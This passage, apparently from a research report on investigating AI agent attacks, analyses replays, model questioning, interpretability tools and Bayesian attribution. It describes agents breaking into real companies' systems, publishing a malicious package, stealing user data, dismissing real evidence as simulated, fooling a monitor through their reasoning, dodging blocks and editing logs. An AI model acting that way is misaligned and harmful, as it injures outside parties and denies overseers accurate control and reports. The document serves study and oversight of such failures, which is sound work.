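This seems to conflict with AISI's results, since AISI's edits included a similar statement and the attacks continued. Where and when the model read the statement may explain the difference. Anthropic put its statement in the newest output, before the model had uploaded anything. In AISI's test, the statement was one remark in a long summary, and the agent had already posted malicious instructions on the maintainer's project.

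Another of Anthropic's experiments supports this explanation. The researchers inserted a message near points where Mythos 5 had done harm. The message said that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of samples when the message was the last thing it had read, 55% when it had taken one turn since the message, 45% after two turns, and 40% after three. It never stopped without the message. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect". An investigator who tested the message in only one position could easily over- or underestimate how much the agent's behaviour depended on its instructions.

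Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target of its exercise. Similar experiments suggest a different cause in this case, which is that the model assumed it had permission. It had already recognised that the company was real, and extra evidence of this made almost no difference. It engaged with the company's systems in about 69% of samples without the extra evidence and 67% with it. A banner saying that access was not permitted reduced this to about 23%, and in almost all of those samples the model only read data. A more forceful message from the operator reduced it to zero. An operator can correct a mistaken assumption about permission more easily than a tendency to ignore evidence.

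Resampling can also show that good behaviour was luck. An internal Anthropic research model broke into a stranger's systems, then recognised a real company's name and stopped. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of samples. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in each block of ten actions, about 43% of runs would stop within 100 actions (1 − 0.945¹⁰). The share would be lower if a model that has carried on once is likely to keep doing so. Anthropic doesn't know which assumption is closer to the truth.

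The research model had started attacking strangers after its assigned target shut down. In another version, Anthropic told it that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, and it gave up in every sample within four turns of finding its target gone. When Anthropic restarted it from a later point, after it had begun to debate whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40% of samples. The early result is good evidence that the model was recklessly pursuing the task rather than a goal of its own, although the promise of no penalty may itself have affected its behaviour.

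### Why a replay is never exact

A replay from late in a transcript includes everything the agent has already done, so it can help explain why the agent continued but not why it began. A full simulation can start at the beginning, but it loses many details of the real incident, one of which may have been the cause.

The edits can also have side effects. AISI replaced misleading words such as "personas" in every version of the summary, so even the version without corrections differed slightly from what the agent had originally read. When Anthropic inserted neutral text into the research model's reasoning, the rate at which it backed off rose from 5.5% to 14%. This could be chance, or the interruption itself may have had an effect. Macar and colleagues found that artificial edits to a chain of thought had small and unstable effects compared with choosing among continuations the model had written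 itself. Changing what the model read is probably safer than inserting text into its reasoning.

Models can sometimes detect tampering with their earlier output. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text that contradicted a model's usual preferences, such as a choice of blockbuster games when the model normally chose indie games. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9–35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and raised no false alarms. It also often returned to its usual preference without reporting anything odd. Across models, detecting the tampering and resisting it were almost unrelated, so investigators can't rule out this resistance by asking the model whether it noticed the tampering.

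In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, the clue was hidden formatting tags that the replay software had added. Removing them substantially changed how often models disowned the text. Investigators should therefore compare the exact input used in the replay with the original input, including parts that people don't normally see.

### Models that suspect a simulation or a test

A model that recognises the outside world in a replay as fake may reasonably conclude that an attack will hurt nobody. This simulation awareness would make the model look more dangerous than it is. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the myNetwork replays for this reason. The model's 32% attack rate in the invented scenarios is also hard to interpret, because in nearly nine out of ten runs it stated that its results were fake.

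Anthropic had the same difficulty with its own full simulations, which gave models exercises they could not solve without leaving the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had correctly described the environment, or at least the people in it, as fake. Such runs can't show whether the model would have stopped had the people been real, or found another excuse.

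However, a model's claim that it is in a simulation is poor evidence that it has noticed real signs of one. Mythos 5 made such claims while it was attacking real people. GPT-6 Astra once called a 64-character code fake because it had miscounted the characters as 63. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's report of simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, where the work was real. They therefore recommend that evaluators take harmful behaviour seriously even if the model says it is in a simulation. An agent that attacks whenever it convinces itself that its situation is simulated is also dangerous in real situations.

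Investigators can reduce the problem by making the simulation more realistic. Souly and colleagues gave the AI that simulated the outside world tools for producing details it tended to get wrong, such as file fingerprints. They also let it go back and correct a reply after the tested model spotted a mistake. GPT-6 Astra still often questioned whether its surroundings were real.

A model may also behave better because it suspects that somebody is testing its alignment. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs in the invented scenarios. Newer Claude models raised it much more often and attacked much less. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from better detection of tests.

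This matters most if investigators suspect a takeover attempt. A model hiding its goal would have reason to behave well if it recognised a replay of its failed attack. A replay that reproduces the attack is therefore much stronger evidence than one that doesn't. If Mythos 5 had stopped in all 25 samples, that might have been because of the corrections or because it recognised an investigation.

### What only the developer can re-run

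Resampling requires the model that carried out the attack, and the outside investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion had no access to the main model involved.

A customer account with the developer may not be enough to re-run an attack. AISI and Anthropic ran their tests with the usual safeguards against hacking switched off. When Anthropic ran the transcripts of three of its incidents through the safeguards it uses for customers, the safeguards triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. If an outsider tried to replay one of these attacks on the public version of a model, the safeguards would probably block it, and the test wouldn't show how the model behaves without them.

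Testing a similar model in place of the suspect can make the suspect look either better or worse than it is. Anthropic tried other models at the points where its incidents turned harmful and recorded how often they declined to take the next step. At the point where Mythos 5 decided to upload its package, Mythos 5 declined in about 23% of samples and Opus 5 declined in all of them. But at the point where the research model began to attack its target's neighbours, Mythos 5 declined in about 38% of samples and Opus 5 almost never did.

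Finding out where a harmful tendency came from requires even more access, because it means changing how a model is trained. Anthropic built a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, in which none of its production models attacked Hugging Face. A version of Opus 4.8 that the company had deliberately trained to cheat on its tasks did so in 38% of runs. This suggests that rewarding cheating during training can lead to such attacks, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI trained its agents that way. Only OpenAI has the training records and the model needed to find out.

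## Questioning the model and examining its internal states

Investigators who still have the model can read the reasoning it wrote during the attack, ask it questions, and search its internal calculations for information it never put into words. Anthropic did all three in 2026 after its models attacked real organisations, and changed its judgement of the models as a result.

### Anthropic's four incidents

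The models were taking capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into a fictional company's systems and find a hidden piece of data. They had internet access because of a configuration mistake, and their instructions didn't limit where they could look.

Claude Mythos 5 read a document that told the fictional company's staff to install a Python package that did not exist, and decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI. It needed an email address to register, and most email providers required a phone number. Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number before it found a free email service that PyPI accepted. Fifteen real systems installed the package. One of them, a security company's scanner, leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter that company's live database.

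In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 turned to the real company with the similar name after it failed to find the data on its assigned target. In the worst run, it downloaded users' email addresses and chat histories and deleted an account.

After its target shut down, the internal research model scanned neighbouring network addresses, assumed the machines there were other contestants' targets, and broke into one. It stopped when it recognised a real company's name.

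The fourth incident occurred in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally disabled its own target and tried to abandon the exercise, but a fault in the harness prevented it. It tried seven more times. It also broke into an outsider's machine, collected passwords and read one person's private information. Anthropic discovered this case only in August, because its first search had missed some transcripts. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

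### Why Anthropic changed its judgement

On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three cases as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", on the grounds that the models had believed, arguably reasonably, that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. This explanation never fitted Opus 4.7 well, since it had recognised that the company was real.

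The evidence for these beliefs was mainly the models' own reasoning. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced a deeper analysis, and in September Anthropic published a harsher assessment. Anthropic found biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence selectively in ways that justified their actions, and recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

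The configuration mistake is still part of the explanation, because the models could not have reached these organisations without internet access. Anthropic still thinks the models were only trying to complete their exercises. METR is conducting a separate review.

### Chain of thought

Anyone who read Mythos 5's reasoning would have found a consistent story. Early on, it wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a real-world attack and "NOT okay". But it decided that the internet was fake, partly because it did not recognise some genuine security certificates and because the systems' clocks showed 2026. When real security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors.

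To find out whether the model could have recognized the evidence as real, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the result of each command by itself and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real. During the incident, the model had clearly called the evidence real after about 1% of its actions. It had described it as simulated after 72% and had not addressed whether it was real after the other 27%.

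This comparison probably exaggerates the bias. The copies were asked directly, which may have made them think more carefully. The original had also read instructions describing a simulation without internet access, which is a good reason to distrust one realistic web page. But that reason weakens as contrary evidence accumulates, and Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the internet was real. The research model did run tests and still misread many of the results. It called 31% of the evidence real, compared with 66% for separate copies.

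Similarly, in the myNetwork case, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file named CLAUDE.md, which gives instructions to an AI coding assistant. A human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave when asked about the maintainer, all supporting the conclusion that he was simulated. If these were ordinary mistakes, some should have supported the conclusion that he was real.

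Biased reasoning can also mislead an automated monitor. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 transcript because the reasoning's talk of a simulation led it to classify the rest as harmless. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. With the research model, however, the monitor caught the attack only because the model had written about the harm it had caused. Investigators therefore need to read a transcript both with and without its chain of thought.

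Statements in a chain of thought deserve more trust when they make the model's own behaviour look worse, because they are harder to explain as excuses. Opus 4.7 made such a statement when it called the people in the stolen database real users. "This is only a simulation" deserves less trust because it gives the model a justification for continuing.

### Follow-up questions

Anthropic also used resampling to question its models. It inserted a message from a human at a chosen point in the transcript and collected many answers.

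Shortly after Mythos 5 decided to upload the package, it acknowledged in about 88% of answers that its actions might affect real systems. The rate had fallen to about 15% by its 250th action and was close to zero when it published the package, even though the evidence that the systems were real had become stronger. The rate rose again to about 40% after the model's second compaction, which replaced its long history with a summary, so that history may have influenced the answers.

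When Anthropic described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read, admissions of possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. Anthropic thinks this suggests that the model suppresses its concerns when it communicates with people. The model may instead be responding to the word "private", which implies that there is something to hide. Anthropic describes the effect as small.

Anthropic also asked Mythos 5 why it was continuing if its actions might be harmful. In 56% of cases the model withdrew its admission and insisted that everything was simulated, and in 7% it stopped or limited its actions. In one exchange it estimated a 5% chance that its target was real, then called this "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2% or less.

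The other models' answers also depended heavily on the question. Opus 4.7 said in 75% of answers that it had permission to access the real company's system. When Anthropic asked who had given it permission, it conceded every time that nobody had. After a questioner accused the research model of explaining away inconvenient evidence, it conceded at least some bias in every answer, but concluded that the internet was real in only 28% of them.

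The research model's answers to hypothetical questions were a poor guide to its behaviour. In 225 of 300 answers, it said it would not take its next step if it knew for certain that the target was real. In 210 of those cases it continued the task anyway, usually after arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing what it planned to do.

### Reading internal states

A language model represents each token it processes as long lists of numbers called activations, which can contain information that does not appear in its output. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) gave a model two similar puzzles, one of which contained a contradiction. The model gave the same answer to both, but its activations for the faulty puzzle matched the phrase "contradiction between the statements".

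A natural language autoencoder translates an activation into a few short paragraphs of English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy, *V*, receives an activation *h* and writes an explanation. The second, *R*, sees only the explanation and tries to reproduce the activation. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average error:

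*L* = E[ ‖*h* − *R*(*V*(*h*))‖² ]

The double bars measure the distance between the original list of numbers and the reconstruction. To judge the result, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compare this error with the error from always guessing the average activation, *h̄*:

Score = 1 − *L* / E[ ‖*h* − *h̄*‖² ]

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the average scores 0. Their autoencoders reached 0.6–0.8.

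Anthropic's other main tool, the template lens, scores single words. Each score measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before that word in a large collection of text. A high score for "perhaps" means the model is in a state that often precedes "perhaps", even if it writes something else.

Anthropic used these tools to look for doubts and excuses that the models had not expressed. The table shows what it found.

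| Model and tool | Signal | How often | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5, template lens | Words of doubt while the reasoning called the environment simulated | 11.6% of token positions | 8.2% in matched text |
| Mythos 5, autoencoder | "This is real" while the reasoning called the environment simulated | 44 of 234 actions (19%) | None reported |
| Mythos 5, autoencoder | Rationalisation in answers that denied harm | 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) | None reported |
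| Research model, autoencoder | Rationalisation in answers that refused hypothetically but carried on | 10 of 210 answers (5%) | No reliable signal when the model accepted that the target was real and stopped |

These results only weakly suggest that the models' statements differed from their internal states. Words of doubt were about 1.4 times as common as in the matched text, but a model may be unsure about many things other than whether its target is real. An explanation that a real payment page had loaded may describe the page rather than a hidden belief about it.

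Anthropic points out a similar problem with the signs of rationalisation. An explanation such as "building a justification for continuing" may just describe the argument the model is writing. The comparison in the last row doesn't rule this out, since a model that stops has no such argument to write. Anthropic still trusts chains of thought and follow-up answers more than these tools, because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

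### How the tools can mislead

An autoencoder's training rewards explanations that help reconstruct an activation, whether or not they are true. One explanation of a rhyme about a rabbit quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, claims about general topics are correct about 64% of the time, and specific quotations or numbers only 24%. Investigators can check such claims against the original text, but they have no similar way to check a claim about what the model was thinking.

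*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether a scoring model could pick out the true explanation of an activation. It picked the true explanation over explanations of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative was a fluent explanation of the same activation with one, two or four false claims, it picked the true one only 56–64% of the time, where chance is 50%. "The model suspects the target is real" and "the model assumes the target is fake" differ by a single claim, so an investigator should not rely on one explanation to tell which is true.

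More training may not reduce these false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as training continued. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that unsupported details increased in tests on other models, although a different training method slowed the increase. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested, among other things, whether the tools could reveal that a model had silently made something up. All the results improved early in training, but some later got worse.

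The template lens has the opposite weakness, because it can find only the concepts that researchers have listed. In Gong and colleagues' tests on open models, it ranked the right multi-word concept among its top ten for only 21.7% of prompts. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which an outside researcher wrote at Anthropic's invitation, describes a related tool, the Jacobian lens, as useful but limited for investigating models.

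There is also good evidence that autoencoders detect something real. When Opus 4.6 was really being tested, their explanations more often suggested that it knew. Making the tests more realistic generally reduced this signal. On seven of the 16 kinds of test, the signal appeared in more than 5% of transcripts even though the model never mentioned a test. It also appeared in two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both of them conversations about designing tests.

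Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also changed a model's behaviour by editing an explanation. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its standing instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. An experiment like this is stronger evidence than an explanation alone because it shows that the information affected the model's behaviour. However, the original behaviour was fragile and disappeared in the public version of the model.

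Failing to find a signal is much weaker evidence than finding one. An autoencoder generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so running it on every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, and researchers have to choose which tokens to examine. In one experiment, the model had openly written that it suspected it was being tested, but a random sample of 50 tokens often missed this suspicion.

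### Finding a planted objective

In a real attack, nobody knows the right answer in advance, so researchers test their methods on models in which they have planted an objective. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, four teams investigated such a model without knowing its objective. Three found it, using interpretability tools, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data.

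Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the exercise with an AI agent auditing a specially trained version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The model had learned from an invented research paper that reward models, which score a model's answers during training, share 52 strange preferences. These ranged from harmless ones, such as chocolate in recipes, to dangerous ones, such as not advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide what it was doing. To succeed, the auditor had to do more than list the model's strange habits. It had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting errors in how reward models score answers.

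Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors without access to the training data succeeded in 12–15% of attempts when they had an autoencoder, and in less than 3% when they didn't, even with other interpretability tools. The Decoder reports that conversation alone almost never worked. The conversation-only result is probably the closest of these to a success rate for interrogating a model that has learned to conceal its objective.

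The experiment does not provide a false-positive rate, because the model was misaligned and the auditor was instructed to find the cause. To learn how often auditors wrongly report misalignment, researchers would have to include some models without hidden objectives and not tell the auditors which they were. The low success rate also makes a negative result weak evidence that a model has no hidden objective. If auditors miss a hidden objective at least 85% of the time, they will usually find nothing whether or not the model has one.

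The result also depended on which layer of the model the researchers examined. An autoencoder trained on a later layer revealed individual preferences but nothing about reward models, so it would not have exposed the motive behind those preferences.

### What a confession or denial is worth

A human suspect may reveal something only the culprit could know, whereas a model under questioning has mostly the same transcript as the investigators. It can process that transcript as the attacking model did, but it can also notice things the attacking model overlooked. Opus 4.7 correctly conceded that nobody had authorised its attack, and it listed actions that investigators could check in the transcript. But this doesn't show that it recognised the lack of permission while it was attacking.

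Training also affects how readily a model confesses. Anthropic put several models at the same point in the Mythos 5 transcript and asked whether the reasoning so far was biased. Mythos 5 admitted bias in about 23% of answers, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 almost always did. Mythos 5 may have been more reluctant because the reasoning was its own, but it also admitted bias in only about 37% of answers about the research model's transcript.

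Training may also explain some of the talk about simulations. Many of the websites and applications that Claude models use in training are simulated. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that the environment was fake, which was true. Training may have made this explanation a habit, but Anthropic did not find that training increased the habit and could not identify a single cause of the biased reasoning.

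Anthropic found that different training could reduce the bias. In the final training of Mythos 5, it had left out some exercises that reward a model for accepting failure, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy. It now considers this a mistake. A version trained with more exercises of this kind had a median score of 2 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4 for the released model.

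A developer could also train a model to admit fault more readily without making it behave any better. Frequent confessions would then reflect the training more than the attack. Investigators could estimate the rate of false confessions by putting the same accusing questions to a model whose actions were authorised and harmless. Until they know that rate, a confession is most useful for deciding which records to check. A denial is even weaker evidence, especially from a model that may have learned to conceal its aims.

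### What "intent" can mean

Investigators can assess intent without settling what it means for a model to hold a belief, a question on which Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed. They can treat an outcome as intended if the agent keeps adjusting its actions to bring it about, which is also the test for a goal. By this standard, Mythos 5 intended to find the hidden data and to get its package onto the fictional company's machines. The package's installation on other systems was a side effect. But when Mythos 5 used the security company's leaked credentials, it was deliberately breaking into that company's database as a means to its goal.

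Investigators can treat knowledge in a similar way, by asking whether information affects what the model says and whether it affects what the model does. In the replays, Mythos 5 attacked even though it said, when asked separately, that this would harm a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues found this gap between statements and actions in most of the models they tested, although in some it was clear only with certain questions. A report that states only that the model "knew" would not show this difference.

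A person who recognised such a risk and carried on would be reckless, and Mythos 5's behaviour was reckless in the same sense, whatever its inner life may be. This does not imply that the model wanted to hurt anyone. A model can also intend to gain access without intending to keep it. To support a claim that an agent was attempting a takeover, investigators would need evidence that it kept trying to gain lasting power even when this did not help with its task. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercises in any of its four cases.

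## Prior probabilities and the costs of a wrong attribution

None of the evidence described so far, from server logs to a model's confession, identifies a culprit with certainty. Investigators have to combine many uncertain clues, and their conclusion also depends on how probable they thought each explanation was beforehand. They may have to act before they are sure, and some mistakes are much more harmful than others.

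### Bayes' rule with four explanations

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for updating probabilities when new evidence arrives. Each explanation starts with a prior probability, which is how probable it was before the evidence. The investigator multiplies this by the likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if the explanation were true, and then divides by the total for all the explanations:

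P(*Hᵢ* | *E*) = P(*E* | *Hᵢ*) × P(*Hᵢ*) / Σⱼ P(*E* | *Hⱼ*) × P(*Hⱼ*)

Here *E* is the evidence, *Hᵢ* is the explanation in question, and the sum covers every explanation on the list. The explanations must not overlap, and the list must include the true one.

Suppose a company has stopped an attack and is considering four explanations. It assigns a prior probability of 60% to unaided human hackers, 30% to humans directing an AI, 9% to a malfunction, and 1% to an AI that nobody directed to attack. An outsider who hijacks an agent through prompt injection counts as a human directing an AI. These priors and the likelihoods in the table are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them.

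The company first learns that the intruder adapted to unexpected obstacles faster than a person could have typed. Later it obtains complete records of what the agent was told, and they contain no human instruction to attack.

| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood of adaptive action at machine speed | Updated probability | Likelihood of complete records with no human instruction | Final probability |
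| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaided human hackers | 60% | 0.01 | 3.7% | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| Humans directing an AI | 30% | 0.5 | 92.1% | 0.01 | 19.7% |
| Malfunction | 9% | 0.02 | 1.1% | 0.9 | 21.2% |
| Undirected AI | 1% | 0.5 | 3.1% | 0.9 | 59.0% |

For the undirected AI, the first multiplication gives 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. The four products add up to 0.1628, so its updated probability is 0.005 / 0.1628, or 3.1%. The updated probabilities then serve as the priors for the second piece of evidence.

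After the first step, the company can be about 95% sure that an AI took part, but the attacker is still very probably a person using an AI. After the second step, the best explanation is an AI acting without human direction, though there is a 41% chance that this explanation is wrong.

The final 59% includes cases where an agent was recklessly pursuing an ordinary task, so it is not the probability of a takeover attempt. If one in a hundred undirected attacks were a takeover attempt, the probability that this attack was one would be about 0.6%.

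### Which evidence did the work

Comparing the explanations in pairs makes it easier to see how each clue changed the odds. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a clue is under one explanation than under another, and multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds. The next table compares the undirected AI with each rival explanation.

| Rival explanation | Odds at the start | Ratio from speed | Ratio from records | Final odds |
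| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaided human hackers | 1 to 60 | 50 | 900 | 750 to 1 |
| Humans directing an AI | 1 to 30 | 1 | 90 | 3 to 1 |
| Malfunction | 1 to 9 | 25 | 1 | 2.8 to 1 |

The speed of the attack was not evidence of whether somebody had ordered it. This is realistic, since the Russian-speaking hackers Otto describes ran a fully automated attack that would also have looked fast and adaptive. Only the records could be used to distinguish an AI following orders from an undirected one. But the records did not help rule out a malfunction. With the records but without the evidence of speed and adaptation, the probability would have been 86.5% for a malfunction and only 9.6% for an undirected AI.

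The answer depends heavily on whether the records are complete. In the campaign that Unit 42 analysed, the hacker gave the order over Telegram, where no victim could see it. If the company's records would miss a human order one time in ten instead of one time in a hundred, human direction becomes the most probable explanation again, at 71.0%, and the undirected AI falls to 21.3%. The company would learn more from checking for missing messages than from collecting more evidence that the intruder was fast.

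In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a software maintainer whom an agent attacked in a blog post estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that its operator ordered or approved the post, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. The agent was active for 59 hours without a real break and wrote long posts faster than a person could have researched them. This is good evidence against a human impostor, but an agent obeying an order could have worked just as fast.

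The evidence that the operator gave no order is weaker. It consists of the operator's denial, the agent's comments that it was corrected only afterwards, and the agent's later apology. The Shamblog acknowledges that the operator has a motive to play down their involvement, and no outsider has seen logs of the messages between operator and agent. The odds of nearly four to one in favour of autonomy therefore depend heavily on the word of an anonymous operator.

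### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose the company in the example has both the agent's transcript and a log from the AI provider, and neither contains an order to attack. If it treats them as independent evidence and applies the same likelihoods twice, the probability of an undirected AI rises from 59.0% to 73.3%, and the probability of human direction falls from 19.7% to 0.3%. But if the provider's log is only a copy of the transcript, it adds no evidence, and the company has nearly ruled out human direction by mistake.

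The right way to assess the second item is to ask how probable it was given the first. A faithful copy would match the original whoever was responsible, so its likelihood ratio is 1. Juchli, Taroni and Aitken (2025), in *Measuring evidential phenomena for complex reasoning patterns about a mass of evidence*, express this with logarithms. They define the weight of evidence, *W*, as the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so that weights can be added:

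*W*(*r*₁, *r*₂) = *W*(*r*₁) + *W*(*r*₂ | *r*₁)

The last term is the weight of the second item once the first is known. In the example, the transcript favours an undirected AI over a directed one with a weight of log₁₀ 90, or 1.95. The copy adds zero, but counting it as independent would bring the total to 3.91, a likelihood ratio of 8,100.

Most pieces of evidence overlap only in part. A second log from separate monitoring software would add some support, but less than its full weight if both systems could miss the same channel. Signs of a machine attacker can overlap too. An ordinary script can produce both high speed and thousands of failed attempts, so an investigator who has already accounted for the speed shouldn't give the failures full weight.

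This kind of error has helped to send an innocent person to prison. In 1999 an English jury convicted Sally Clark of murdering two of her sons, who had died in infancy. Dawid (2008) describes the expert evidence that the chance of one sudden infant death in a family like hers was 1 in 8,500. The expert also testified that the risk of a second death was essentially the same as that of the first, which would make the chance of two about 1 in 73 million. But brothers share genes and a home, so one natural death can make another more likely. The figure also needed to be compared with the chance of a double infant murder, which is extremely rare as well. An appeal court quashed the conviction in 2003.

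### How sure is sure enough

A probability doesn't tell anyone what to do. That also depends on what each possible mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that the AI attacked without direction, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of missing a real case. If correct decisions cost nothing, acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, because it is a mistake only if the AI was not responsible. Doing nothing has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Acting is better when:

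(1 − *p*) × *F* < *p* × *M*

which rearranges to:

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

This applies a more general rule, to choose whatever has the lowest expected cost, which Elkan (2001) gives for automated classification in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. Doctors have an equivalent formula for deciding when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) credits it to Pauker and Kassirer. In the medical version, *F* is the net harm of treating a healthy patient and *M* is the net benefit of treating a sick one. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that a doctor may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but will want to be almost certain of cancer before starting chemotherapy.

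Suppose that needlessly isolating a model does 1 unit of harm, in lost work and annoyed customers, and leaving a dangerous one running does 49. The company should then isolate the model if the probability that it is dangerous is above 1 / (1 + 49), or 2%. If falsely announcing to the public that an AI attacked on its own does 9 units of harm and delaying a true announcement does 1, the company should wait to announce until it is 90% sure.

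In the worked example, the company should isolate the model as soon as it has the evidence of speed, when the probability of an undirected AI is only 3.1% and it should still think a human was probably in charge. It shouldn't make the announcement even at the end, when the probability is 59.0%. Both decisions are reasonable, though an outsider might find it suspicious that the company has isolated a model it declines to blame.

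The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, and people can disagree about that ratio. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a factor for how heavily a particular patient weighs the harms of treatment against those of the disease. A similar weighting applies to AI developers, because the developer bears the cost of a false alarm while other people bear much of the cost of a missed attack. If a developer counted only a tenth of the cost of a missed attack, its threshold for isolating the model would rise from 2% to about 17%, and it would keep running the model at a probability of 3.1%.

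The formula also assumes that the probability and the costs are judged separately. Someone who rates a takeover attempt as more probable because it would be disastrous counts the disaster twice. The basic version is meant for cases where no further test is available, but investigators can often wait for more records. Waiting is usually sensible before an announcement but risky if the agent is still running. The costs are guesses, as they often are in medicine. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* gives the psychological burden of preventive surgery as an example of something hard to quantify.

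### The case for starting with ordinary explanations

Most attacks with a known culprit have come from people. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public list of 289 reported attacks since 2023 with known or suspected AI use, classifies 197 as attacks in which the AI only assisted a human, 67 as semi-autonomous and 25 as run by the AI on its own. People may have ordered some or all of those 25, because the list grades only how much of the work the AI did. Switzerland recently confirmed its first five attacks using AI agents, four of them successful, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Such cases are a reason to expect more AI use in attacks, but investigators still have reason to look for the people behind them.

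At least before the summer of 2026, there was also little sign that agents had lasting plans of their own. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an advocacy newsletter with reason to stress the danger, acknowledges that METR had not concluded that the agents it studied had coherent long-term goals. The agents cheated and deceived when their tasks were hard and they had little supervision.

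Wrongly blaming an AI also does harm. If a developer blames its AI for several attacks that turn out to be ordinary crimes, people will be slower to act on the next warning. While investigators study the model, human attackers have time to destroy evidence and try again. A company may also blame its AI to protect an employee who gave the order or left it unsupervised.

### The case for taking an undirected AI more seriously

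If investigators wrongly blame a human hacker, the model keeps running, possibly in thousands of copies. Something similar happened in July 2026, when OpenAI treated its agents' takeover of a server mainly as a weakness in the server. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the agents then re-created the message board the company had deleted. OpenAI knew that the agents were its own, and a developer that suspected an outsider would have had even less reason to stop them.

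Estimates from before that summer are also out of date. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a METR catalogue compiled mostly in early 2026, lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. No agent in these cases took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase evidence from its logs. Within months, OpenAI's agents were falsifying transcripts and editing log files.

*Researchers link more cyberattacks to OpenAI agent swarm* (Deutscher, 2026) describes three more undirected attacks that the nonprofit Transluce has since identified. In one, OpenAI was testing whether agents could answer questions about Australia. When the agents could not find the answers in public sources, they broke into a government health statistics website and downloaded unpublished figures, though no patient data. Cloudflare, a security service, had blocked two of their attempts, so they switched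 to a server that developers used for testing. Transluce also linked OpenAI's agents to an attack on Data USA, a site that displays public statistics. The third attack was on a digital library at the University of New Mexico, and it is unclear whose agents were responsible.

In the *AI Hacking Incidents* list, the AI carried out attack work itself in none of the 27 cases from 2024, 13 of the 80 from 2025, and 79 of the 177 from 2026 up to November 17. Part of this rise may come from people looking harder, since the list can include only attacks that somebody noticed and wrote up. Older figures could also understate AI involvement, because investigators who always assume a human culprit will record human culprits, and their records will then seem to justify the assumption. *ARCANE* (2026), a proposed system for attributing human attacks with Bayes' rule, gives older evidence less weight as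 time passes, which would be sensible here too.

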